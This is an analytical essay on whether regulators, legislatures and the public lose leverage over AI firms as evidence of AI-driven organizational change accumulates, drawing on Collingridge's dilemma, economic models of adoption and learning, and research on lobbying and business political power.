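# Does outsiders' power to intervene shrink as evidence of AI-driven organizational change grows?

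## The argument that evidence and the power to act move in opposite directions

Companies and public bodies are giving AI systems work that people used to do, including some decision-making and supervision. According to an old argument from the study of technology, people outside these organizations are likely to be able to do least about the change when they understand it best. By then, the firms that build the systems will be rich and influential, governments will rely on their products, and the old way of working will be gone. The opposing view is that visible harm and public anger give outsiders power they lacked before anything went wrong.

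In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) conclude that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time even though information improves. Their example is a financial regulator who suspects a flaw in an automated stock-trading tool that much of the market uses. Suppose she has a few odd trades and one engineer's warning. She can restrict the tool now, though its maker will correctly reply that she has no proof, or she can collect data for a year while more brokers connect their systems to the tool and losses perhaps start to spread from one to the next. Kolt and colleagues compare this to pandemic lockdowns, which do far more good before a virus has spread than after.

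The comparison fits only in part. A late lockdown fails even if everyone obeys it, because the harm has already spread. In the argument about AI firms, a late intervention may also fail because people no longer have to obey it.

AI-driven organizational change is the transfer of work, decisions and supervision inside an organization from people to AI systems, and the resulting changes in its structure. Outsiders are people and bodies with no decision-making role inside a firm: legislators, regulators, courts, customers, unions, the press, the public and foreign governments. Leverage is the ability to change what a firm does with consequences the outsider is willing to accept. That willingness matters as much as the ability. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, describes China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2023, which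 wiped trillions of dollars off their share value. The Chinese government accepted those losses, and the essay expresses doubt that the US or the EU would.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of the argument is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Avoiding a technology's bad effects, he wrote, requires knowing that it does or will do harm and being able to change it. His dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and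 used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today anyone can measure those effects, but changing the car is very hard.

The dilemma combines an information problem and a power problem, which have different remedies. The information problem is that many effects appear only once people use a technology at scale. Research, monitoring and compulsory disclosure can ease it. The power problem is partly physical and economic, because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. It is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes how constituencies form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. Genus and Stirling stress this political side in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, writing that Collingridge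 wanted people who usually have no say in innovation to gain one against incumbent interests.

Croy objects that knowledge comes by degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could say much more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car, so regulators rarely face a simple choice between knowing too little and being unable to act. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This makes his claim hard to test, because a defender can always label any control that worked as "early" and any that failed as "late".

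Past regulation has also gone better than the dilemma predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and judges that the industrial democracies did remarkably well. Advocates of control often lost at first and won later, because an activity's harm became easier to prove as it grew and engineers made the remedies cheaper. Cars, for example, were cleaned up only after millions of polluting ones were on the road. This is evidence against any general law that outsiders' power shrinks, though the article counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. It also lists AI among the hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that rules easily miss their target. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) points out that Collingridge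 himself did not think his dilemma insurmountable. He recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct.

### Five premises

Writers on AI often state the conclusion whole. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, warns in *The closing window for AI governance* that the opportunity to establish basic rules diminishes as AI advances and spreads. *The Closing Window* (2026) holds that governments may lose the option to restrain AI development even if most people agree by then that restraint is necessary. Such claims are hard to test in one piece. Applied to organizational change, the argument needs five premises, and they concern above all the frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models:

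1. Outsiders' evidence about the change improves with time.
2. The firms' revenue and political influence grow.
3. Governments come to depend on the firms' systems.
4. Automation becomes costly to reverse.
5. Nothing restores leverage once outsiders have lost it.

Premises 2 to 4 describe separate ways of losing leverage. On influence, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to follow the preferences of concentrated industries, in part because officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the companies they are supposed to regulate. On dependence, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists privatized infrastructure such as cloud computing, along with lobbying and donations, among the means by which companies check the state. The fourth premise concerns lock-in, where past adoption makes leaving a technology or supplier harder than staying, even if a better choice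 exists. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines can all make a path hard or impossible to leave, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. These mechanisms are plausible, but data are needed to show how strongly they operate on AI firms.

If all five premises hold, leverage falls for as long as outsiders wait, and at some point it drops below what any useful intervention requires. Evidence that arrives after that point cannot help them control anything, however good it is. Outsiders would then have reason to act on thin evidence, or at least to secure powers early that they can use later. That reason is stronger the faster leverage falls relative to the growth of understanding, which the political economist Steven Callander has modelled as a race between policymakers and industry. Waiting a year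 is sensible if understanding doubles in that time and leverage falls by a tenth, but it is a serious mistake if leverage halves and understanding barely improves.

Other combinations lead to other conclusions:

- If premise 1 fails while leverage declines, there is no trade-off. Waiting costs power and buys no knowledge, so the case for early action, or for forcing firms to disclose, becomes stronger.
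- If premise 2 holds without 3 and 4, the obstacle is political. A legislature that found the votes could still impose the change cheaply.
- If only premise 4 holds among the three, governments keep their power and face a rising bill for using it.
- If premises 2 to 4 hold and premise 5 fails, leverage sinks and then returns, perhaps suddenly. What matters then is whether anyone has a workable proposal ready.
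- If premises 2, 3 and 4 all fail, the ordinary advice to learn first and regulate afterwards is sound.

Even together, these reasons support a weaker conclusion than the one in some versions of the argument. *The Closing Window* distinguishes futures in which restraint has become effectively impossible from those in which it is possible at great economic, political or social cost. Wealth, dependence and lock-in mostly raise that cost. The paper's grounds for impossibility are instead the spread of computing hardware, methods that let developers train models across scattered machines, and the automation of AI research.

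Acting early also has risks. CFG calls for urgency but worries that the European Union's AI Act came too soon and may commit institutions to a path that AI will not follow. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that companies that call for prompt rules often help write them, and that the rules then protect incumbents from competitors. An early rule can leave outsiders with less leverage than they had before.

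### One firm or the industry, authority or use

An agency that cancels a contract may well change what that supplier does, but it changes little about the industry if a rival sells the agency a similar system the next month. Conversely, a legislature may be able to pass a rule for every firm but be unable to discipline the one firm whose service it cannot replace. Firms can exploit this dependence. CFG notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic, which forces outsiders to weigh their own losses when they consider a rule.

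The concentration of the AI industry makes outside intervention harder in one way and easier in another. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), observes that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the main chokepoints of frontier AI: computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. He treats this as the greatest barrier to coordinated action, since large parts of the economy now depend on those firms' success. But a few firms in a few countries are also easier to find, inspect and bind than an industry of thousands. If training across scattered machines becomes practical, that advantage weakens, and outsiders could lose leverage over the industry while their leverage over any single firm stays unchanged.

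A regulator can have legal authority but lack the practical ability to use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists legal authority as one of four components of the capacity for control, along with technical competency, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support. Chesterman's example is the US AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips.

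A change of government explains that episode without any growth in the firms' power, and a later government could reverse course again. But the episode does show that a count of statutes and powers will overstate leverage. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says that interest in regulating AI is weakest among the actors best placed to do it. Under the stricter definition of leverage, a government that holds a power but won't accept the consequences of using it has authority but little leverage.

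### Why organizational change is harder to act on than a faulty product

More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities because of the drug thalidomide, and the United States responded by requiring rigorous clinical trials for new drugs. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the case to show that regulation can be a foundation for an industry. It also shows that a harm is easy to act on when it comes from one product, the injury is visible, the victims can be identified, and the remedy follows from the failure.

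An insurer might automate its claims department over three years. An AI system first drafts letters, then recommends decisions, then settles small claims alone, and finally checks the work of other AI systems while two managers review samples. Each step has a commercial reason, and none stands out as a major change. The people who lose out are scattered: a customer with a slightly worse settlement, a graduate who would have had a junior post, a manager who no longer knows enough to overrule the system. None of them could show a court or a newspaper what the reorganization as a whole had done. Organizational change is close to an extreme case of the pattern described in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in which an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and private while its harms are delayed, diffuse and collective.

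Organizational change is also hard to observe from outside. CFG points out that satellites can find a large data centre but reveal almost nothing about what its owner is doing inside, and an office reorganization is even less visible. Outsiders depend on former employees, on indirect signs such as hiring, and on what firms choose to publish, including AI firms' own figures for how much of their work AI systems do. They may come to see clearly that firms have changed but still not know who now makes which decisions. Premise 1 is therefore less certain for organizational change than it was for smog, even though it looks like the safest of the five.

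Some of the best-controlled technologies have advantages that AI-driven organizational change lacks. Civil aviation and nuclear power concentrate their risks in standardized aircraft or a limited number of plants, under technically competent operators, and people dread the accidents so much that hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. An ordinary office has no accident comparable to a plane crash. It also has no product to withdraw, as a drug company does, so an insurer told to restore human judgement has to find people who still know how to exercise it.

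### What would count as evidence

Revenue growth alone is weak evidence for premise 2, since a rich firm can still lose a political fight. Binding rules that firms opposed are better evidence. The premise gains support if such rules pass less often, or in weaker form, as the firms' revenue and political spending rise, and it loses support if legislatures keep passing them over united opposition. Laws that the firms endorsed don't count either way. Public statements in favour of regulation are also poor evidence because, as Chesterman notes, technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice.

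A government's attempt to leave an AI supplier tests Premise 3. If an agency drops a supplier and is working normally again within months, at a tolerable switching cost (the money, time and lost performance needed to replace one system or supplier with another), that is evidence against dependence on that firm. It is not evidence against dependence on the industry if the replacement is another frontier model. Repeated extensions, exemptions for an indispensable supplier, or a ban that officials quietly fail to apply would support the premise.

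The natural way to test premise 4 is to study organizations that automated a task and later returned it to people. Their experience should show whether going back gets harder the longer a task has been automated. Large savings from automation do not show this, because a firm may keep a system simply because it works well. Evidence for the premise would have to come from cases in which an organization wanted to go back and found that the staff, the skills or the records were gone.

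Premise 5 is the most sweeping, and a single clear counterexample would refute it in its absolute form. *The Digital Gorilla* observes that states have historically expanded their powers in crises. Chesterman says that major change in global institutions requires crisis, and cites the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. But these examples leave out disasters that didn't lead to new institutions. Chesterman himself mentions climate change, a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus and still too little action. A fair test would start from the harms, count how many led to binding rules, and check whether those rules still constrained firms some years later. It would give most weight to cases where the industry was already rich and the government already depended on it.

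## Models of waiting, learning and losing authority

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural land whose future value is uncertain. They found that waiting has a value of its own because it keeps a choice open until better information arrives. Economists now call this quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Quasi-option value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime.

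The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. In the next period, farming would yield 140, while the standing forest would be worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. A government that decides today has to rely on the forest's average value, but one that waits can keep the forest if it is worth 320 and clear it if it is worth 60. The expected value of waiting is 232, more than that of either clearing the forest now or committing to preserve it forever.

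Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define the term as the value of preserving the land for someone who will learn the truth before choosing again, minus the value of preserving it for someone who will have to choose again without learning. The difference is never negative, because a person with more information can always make at least as good a choice. But developing the land at once may still be worth more than waiting, and Arrow and Fisher never denied it. Quasi-option value can also be small. The OECD reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count a forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

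The same reasoning can favour early or late action, depending on which step is irreversible. An insurer that automates its claims department will find the change hard to undo, so quasi-option value favours keeping the human staff a while longer. A legislature deciding whether to restrict such systems may also have reason to wait, because its rule would impose costs that nobody can recover and next year's evidence may show that the rule was unnecessary. But firms keep automating while the legislature waits, so the delay may close off choices that a rule would have kept open. The OECD describes this problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the warming that builds up during a delay can't be reversed.

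Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and every loss is in a sense permanent. For AI, it is more useful to ask how hard a change would be to reverse and whether anyone could still order the reversal.

### Learning by waiting or by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector using it has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability. A planner who wants the best for society decides which sectors switch, and when. She learns simply because time passes,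 as each year without a disaster makes her a little more confident that none is coming.

The planner lets a sector switch once its extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster in the next moment, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the lasting loss from being stuck. Adoption therefore starts in the least dangerous sectors and spreads slowly, speeding up only when the planner is fairly sure that the technology is safe. In a numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster takes twenty years on average to arrive, and half of the adopting sectors get stuck. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability is still about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about forty years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost sixty if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

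Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that rapid growth makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The result holds only if the damage is large, and in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

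Private firms in the model adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax on use in each sector corrects both problems. A uniform tax slows adoption but can't change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

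The model assumes a planner whose power never declines. Sectors can get stuck with the technology, but no firm becomes strong enough to refuse the tax. The model therefore shows why it matters whether automation can be undone, which is the report's fourth premise, but it leaves out firms' political influence. The share of sectors that get stuck is also an assumption, chosen for illustration rather than measured.

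In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning and gives different advice. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using the technology. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so it is zero if nobody adopts.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 2 per period at full adoption, causes damage of 7 per period if it is harmful, and is harmful with probability 0.3. One period of full use loses 0.1 on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse it. But if that period reveals whether AI is harmful, and she can then switch it off, she should adopt it everywhere. With probability 0.7 AI is safe and she gains another 2 in the next period, so her expected total, including the first-period loss and ignoring discounting,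 is 1.3.

If she can't switch the technology off, adopting it across the whole economy loses 0.2 over the two periods, because any harm continues. Adopting it in half the economy still gains about 0.2, because if the technology is harmful, there is an even chance that the harm will show, and she can then keep it out of the other half.

Gans's general results follow this pattern. When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use is a reason to adopt faster, unless the planner is so pessimistic that she shouldn't adopt AI at all. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner becomes more cautious, while a moderately pessimistic one has a reason to allow some use that she would otherwise forbid. If researchers can discover the harms in a laboratory, the planner doesn't need to speed up adoption to learn about them, and irreversibility is again a reason for an optimistic planner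 to delay.

Fisher and Hanemann described the same disagreement about land in 1985. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil offshore, but biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann added that the amount of development needed to get the information also matters. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm rises in step with adoption, so a large rollout always reveals more than a small one. If a trial in a few offices revealed nearly as much, most of the case for rapid adoption would disappear. His popular article in Project Syndicate, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

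Laboratories and small trials won't reveal every effect of AI-driven organizational change. A laboratory can measure how often a claims system makes mistakes but, as Gans notes of laboratory testing generally, it can't show how people adjust once the technology is in wide use. Suppose insurers stop training junior staff and run short of experienced managers ten years later. A trial in one office wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that office could have hired managers trained elsewhere. Outsiders may have to let adoption go a long way before they have evidence of this kind of harm.

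### Firms that know more than the regulator

Sometimes the firms already know what the regulator is waiting to learn. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) model a regulator who must approve or refuse a new technology when only the firms know how good the resulting products will be. The firms lobby her, but she can't verify what they tell her. If the incumbent that dominates the existing market is also the only firm developing the new technology, it recommends approval only when its new product would be better than its old one, and the regulator can safely follow its advice.

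Competition spoils this arrangement because the incumbent now opposes even a good innovation if a rival would win the new market. A newcomer earns nothing while the old technology stays, so it recommends any innovation that would win it the market, including a harmful one. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its support. With more firms, the incumbent is less likely to win, so it has a reason to recommend a good innovation less often. A regulator who refuses by default then approves fewer innovations, and one who approves by default is less likely to find out that an innovation is harmful.

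Callander and Li point to FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the dominant radio company, told the US regulator that FM would interfere with AM networks and with early television. The regulator cited these untestable fears when it imposed restrictions that held FM back for well over a decade.

The reassuring result about a single firm depends on a strong assumption, that harm occurs only when the winning product is a poor one. A monopolist in the model therefore never prefers a harmful product to the one it already sells. But an automated claims system could be very profitable because it underpays customers, and then the maker's interests and the regulator's would diverge even without competitors. The model also leaves out hard evidence, which inspectors could collect or a law could force firms to disclose. It still gives a reason to doubt the first premise, that outsiders' evidence improves with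 time. If the knowledge is inside the firms, a regulator can wait for years without getting it, and asking more firms may not help.

### Callander's race

The planner or regulator in these three models has the same authority at the end as at the beginning. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, drops that assumption. Callander accepts Gans's view that society learns about AI mostly by using it, and adds that the growth that produces this knowledge also produces an interest group. Gans treated reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases. In Callander's account, policymakers become less able to reverse adoption as the industry grows, because the industry uses its political power to stop them. They may therefore be unable to pass the right rule by the time they have identified it.

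Callander starts from the premise that elected officials care about votes. They can ignore voters who don't know about an issue or wouldn't change their vote because of it. Following the economist Mancur Olson, he therefore pays less attention to opinion polls than to the organized groups on each side and the votes they can deliver.

A group's power has four sources. *Numbers* are the votes within the industry and its value chain, which includes the businesses that supply it or build on its products. *Message* is the public's sympathy for the group. *Money* pays for things like campaign donations. *Coverage* is where the group's votes are located, since the same number of votes can decide many seats or none under a given electoral rule. The cryptocurrency industry is cited as a warning because it used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in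 the 2024 US elections. This shows how fast an industry's money can enter politics, though large contributions do not by themselves change the law.

Callander also argues that politics can lock in a technology. The first firms in a market are also the first to acquire political power. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers foresee this, so they stay close to the established approach and hope to beat the older firms at it. The industry is then left with whatever method its first firms happened to try. Lock-in can also come from accumulated experience with one method, which brings some benefit, but Callander sees no benefit in the political kind.

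This gives outsiders fewer alternatives to demand. Leaving politics aside, Gans similarly argues that by the time regulators discover a harm, firms may have developed the prevailing architecture so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible.

The chapter is a verbal argument with no formal model. Callander gives no rate at which political power grows or knowledge accumulates, so policymakers can't use his account to judge whether they are ahead in the race or how long they have left. He thinks the problem can be eased, for instance by giving an agency authority over AI early or by keeping the industry's money separate from its jobs and public appeal.

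### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the decision to wait depends on later authority. Suppose AI-driven change in some industry will cause serious harm with probability 0.3, and the harm would cost 100. Outsiders can prevent it by acting now at a cost of 15. If they wait, they learn whether the change will cause harm. If it won't, they pay nothing. If it will, action costs 40, because many more firms have to change by then, and it succeeds with probability *s*. If the attempt fails, the harm occurs but the 40 isn't spent, as when a bill never passes and nobody has to comply with it.

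The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × [40*s* + 100(1 − *s*)], or 30 − 18*s*. If outsiders are certain to succeed later, *s* is 1 and waiting costs 12. That is 3 less than acting now, and the difference is the benefit of learning first. Waiting costs less than acting now only if *s* exceeds 0.83.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 15 |
| Wait, with *s* = 0.5 | 21 |
| Spend 1 now to raise *s* to 0.95, then wait | 13.9 |

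With even odds of success, waiting is clearly worse than acting now. But the option with the lowest cost is to secure authority first and decide later whether to intervene. Securing authority costs 1 in this example, which might represent passing a law now that lets an agency intervene if the harm appears. Even if it cost 2, this option would still cost slightly less than acting immediately.

Other numbers change the ranking. If the probability of harm is 0.2, waiting with even odds has an expected loss of 14 and beats acting now, although securing authority first lowers the loss further, to 9.6. If instead a failed attempt incurs the 40 as well as the harm, as it might when a law passes and firms comply on paper without preventing anything, waiting beats acting now only if *s* exceeds 0.9. A low *s* can also have causes that no statute would fix, as with the late lockdown in Kolt and colleagues'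 comparison.

The same numbers can express Callander's race. Suppose *s* starts at 0.95 and loses a twentieth of its value each year, falling to about 0.86 after two years and 0.81 after three. Outsiders should wait to learn the truth if that takes two years, but if it takes three, they should act now or find a way to stop *s* from falling.

### What changes if evidence raises *s*

The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim of steady decline, which assumes that the industry's political power rises steadily with its size. Callander himself says that an interest group's power is not proportional to its market power. Of his four sources of political power, only money follows revenue at all closely. The number of supporters may grow as more businesses build on the systems, but those systems may also replace workers who vote. Geographic coverage may hardly improve if new jobs and data centres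 go to districts that already have them. Public sympathy can fall while revenue rises. Opponents can organize too, and Callander's method requires counting the groups on both sides. Statistical tests are needed to establish whether size has brought influence in practice.

Evidence of harm affects *s* mainly through its message. Gans says that harms discovered in real use are clearly real and so motivate a strong regulatory response. If he is right, *s* may fall during quiet years and jump when people see the harm. The worked example depends on the value of *s* after the jump, because outsiders try to intervene only when the danger has turned out to be real. An industry's record of defeating bills in quiet years could therefore be a poor guide to whether it can defeat them after a scandal.

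Suppose outsiders' chance of success, *s*, is 0.5 in ordinary politics and rises to 0.9 after visible harm. The expected loss from waiting is then 13.8, less than from acting now, even if nobody has spent anything on future authority. This brings Callander's model closer to Gans's reversible case, where learning by use favours faster adoption. But the event that convinces the public is itself harmful. If it causes a further loss of 4, waiting no longer has an advantage, and if it causes a further loss of 10, the expected loss from waiting rises to 16.8. The prospect of a disaster that restores outsiders' power therefore justifies waiting only if the disaster is small. Once a disaster has happened, it still gives people who waited a better chance of intervening successfully.

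Outsiders may also get more than one attempt. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability 0.875, enough to make waiting better than acting now if no harm built up between attempts. In politics, however, attempts are seldom independent, because the industry that defeated the first bill is usually still there to fight the second, with the same lobbyists and perhaps more money.

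The effect of evidence also depends on who sees it and in what form. A regulator can learn from a confidential audit that a claims system underpays customers, without any votes changing as a result. A recording of one customer's ordeal can change many votes, even though it doesn't show how common the problem is. AI-driven organizational change is likely to produce more evidence of the first kind, such as audits and employment statistics, because its effects are gradual and fall on scattered people. Such evidence can improve for years without raising *s*, and the decline that Callander describes would continue during that time.

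## Firms' revenue and their political influence

Callander expects an industry to gain political power as it grows, and premise 2 applies the same idea to AI firms. Few people doubt that these firms' revenue is rising, but it is harder to establish whether their influence is rising with it. Research on other industries provides good evidence that large firms spend more on politics than small ones, but much weaker evidence that the spending gets them the laws they want.

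### Lobbying after a merger

Revenue usually grows gradually, alongside many other things that affect lobbying, so its effect is hard to isolate. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) studied mergers instead, because a merger changes competition in an industry on a known date. They combined merger records for about 15,000 companies that file accounts in the United States with those companies' federal lobbying reports and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. For the years before each merger, they added the two companies' spending together so that the merged company wouldn't appear to spend more simply because it used to be two.

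After the average merger, the companies spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying in each half-year, an increase of roughly 15 to 35 per cent. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis that rise could have been due to chance. Mergers also led some companies to open their first in-house lobbying office. Companies with such an office usually kept lobbying, doing so in 87 per cent of the remaining half-years.

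Companies choose when to merge, so a firm that expected trouble in Washington might have merged and lobbied for the same reason. Cowgill and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis based on merger waves, periods when mergers become common across the economy, and got similar results. They also found little sign that companies had lobbied harder beforehand to win approval for the merger. Their paper has not yet gone through peer review.

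The paper explains the result with a model in which competing firms lose part of the benefit of a favourable rule. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of P = A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, Q is the firms' total output, and R is the help they get from regulation, such as a tax on a foreign rival's product. Each unit costs 1 to make. The two firms earn a joint profit of 2(A + R − 1)²/9 if they compete and (A + R − 1)²/4 if they merge. A little more help from regulation is therefore worth an eighth more to the merged firm than to the two rivals together, because competition would make the rivals pass more of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. With a very large number of firms, competition would remove the whole gain, and no firm would have a reason to lobby.

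In this model, a larger market also makes favourable rules more valuable, which fits premise 2. The statistical estimates don't test this, because they hold revenue constant and so measure the effect of weaker competition, not greater wealth. Cowgill and colleagues report that larger companies lobby more, and that lobbying rises further after a merger between large companies. They also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship across industries between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying money. For AI, this evidence makes consolidation a better warning sign than revenue. The research gives a clear reason to expect more lobbying if one frontier firm bought another, but little basis for predicting what would happen to lobbying if two rivals both tripled their sales.

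### Money and results

A firm can spend a great deal on lobbying and still lose. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues through the US federal government for four years to see who got what they wanted. They picked lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked what issue each was spending the most time on that week, so that the sample would not include only famous issues. They also interviewed people on the other sides of each issue. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

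In *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), a conference paper from the same project, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues compared the rival sides on each issue. The richer side won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on which resource they counted. They wrote that if money bought influence, the split should have been more like 80/20, or at least 60/40.

Two of their cases show what can keep lobbying from succeeding. American banks have money, many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district, and they tried for decades to stop credit unions from expanding. They kept losing, partly because the public sees credit unions as small and friendly, and partly because credit unions have a federal regulator whose job is to keep them in business. In the second case, nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3 per cent telephone tax that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American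 War. Nobody organized against them, and in 2000 the House passed their bill with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ended before the bill passed. By the next session, the budget surplus that made the tax cut affordable had vanished.

Leech and colleagues also found that heavy spending on one side often brings out opponents on the other, and that rich and poor groups often work together. For example, the telephone companies funded the entire campaign against the tax but recruited consumer groups to speak for the campaign. When Leech and colleagues compared whole coalitions, the only resource with a statistically significant link to success was support from middle-ranking government allies.

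The 60 per cent failure rate is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because most of the failed campaigns were attempts to change policy, while many AI firms in the United States mainly want to prevent new rules. The bias towards the status quo that defeated the telephone companies would help these firms even if they spent nothing. Existing rules may also reflect fights that wealthy interests won years earlier. A study that starts from today's law and follows attempts to change it can't detect that influence.

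The project's later work shows where business has an advantage. When business and citizen groups opposed each other, each side won about 40 per cent of the time after four years, according to Brown in The Hill. After two years, citizen groups had won 56 per cent of the time and business 24 per cent. But four of the researchers report on the political science site Good Authority that business often succeeded when nobody opposed it, as when companies sought money for army helicopters. Citizen groups without opponents usually failed because policymakers ignored them. Business groups also have the resources to pursue many small issues at once, while poorer groups have to save their effort for the biggest fights. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found a similar pattern. Business did worse than citizen groups overall but could protect its interests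 when there was little conflict or when the European Parliament had a restricted role.

### Why firms spend so little on campaigns

Companies spend far less on politics than they would if contributions bought laws as cheaply as people imagine. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) returns to it. The paper discusses one estimate, which implies that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth over $5 billion across five years, a far higher return than any ordinary investment. Yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee, the legal vehicle for collecting employees' donations and passing them to candidates. The committees that existed gave an average of $1,700 to a candidate, when the law allowed $10,000.

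Ansolabehere and colleagues then surveyed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They also analyzed the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, scoring each member from 0 to 100 on how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change of party in the district was associated with more than 30. But donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and when the researchers compared each member only with his or her own record in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

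They conclude that most political giving resembles giving to charity. People give because they care about politics and can afford to, and they give more as their incomes rise. If that is right, AI founders will spend more on elections as they get richer, whether or not the spending gains them influence, so a rise in their spending would be poor evidence that their influence is growing.

Two things limit how far this carries over to 2026. First, a recorded vote is the most visible stage of making a law, and Leech and colleagues note that scholars have had somewhat more success linking contributions to private access and committee work, although those findings are disputed too. Second, the paper came out before super PACs existed. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. In the 2000 election, all political action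 committees together spent about $20 million on independent campaigns for or against candidates. In 2026, a single AI-funded network spent more than twice as much, before adjusting for inflation, and its money came mostly from a handful of very rich people. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that interest groups had little leverage because politicians could raise enough from millions of small donors. That argument is less reassuring when one group can spend $8 million in a single district.

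### Quiet and noisy issues

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) makes sense of these mixed results. He argues that business influence depends on salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. Business usually gets the rules it wants when salience is low, but loses much of its advantage as salience rises.

Culpepper tested this in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands by studying the rules for hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers matter to the public because they can lead to layoffs and reorganizations, but the public rarely follows the legal details, and parties and legislatures largely stay out of the issue. Managers follow the details closely, and they got the rules they wanted through their capacity to lobby and legislators' willingness to defer to them. Campaign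 donations played little part.

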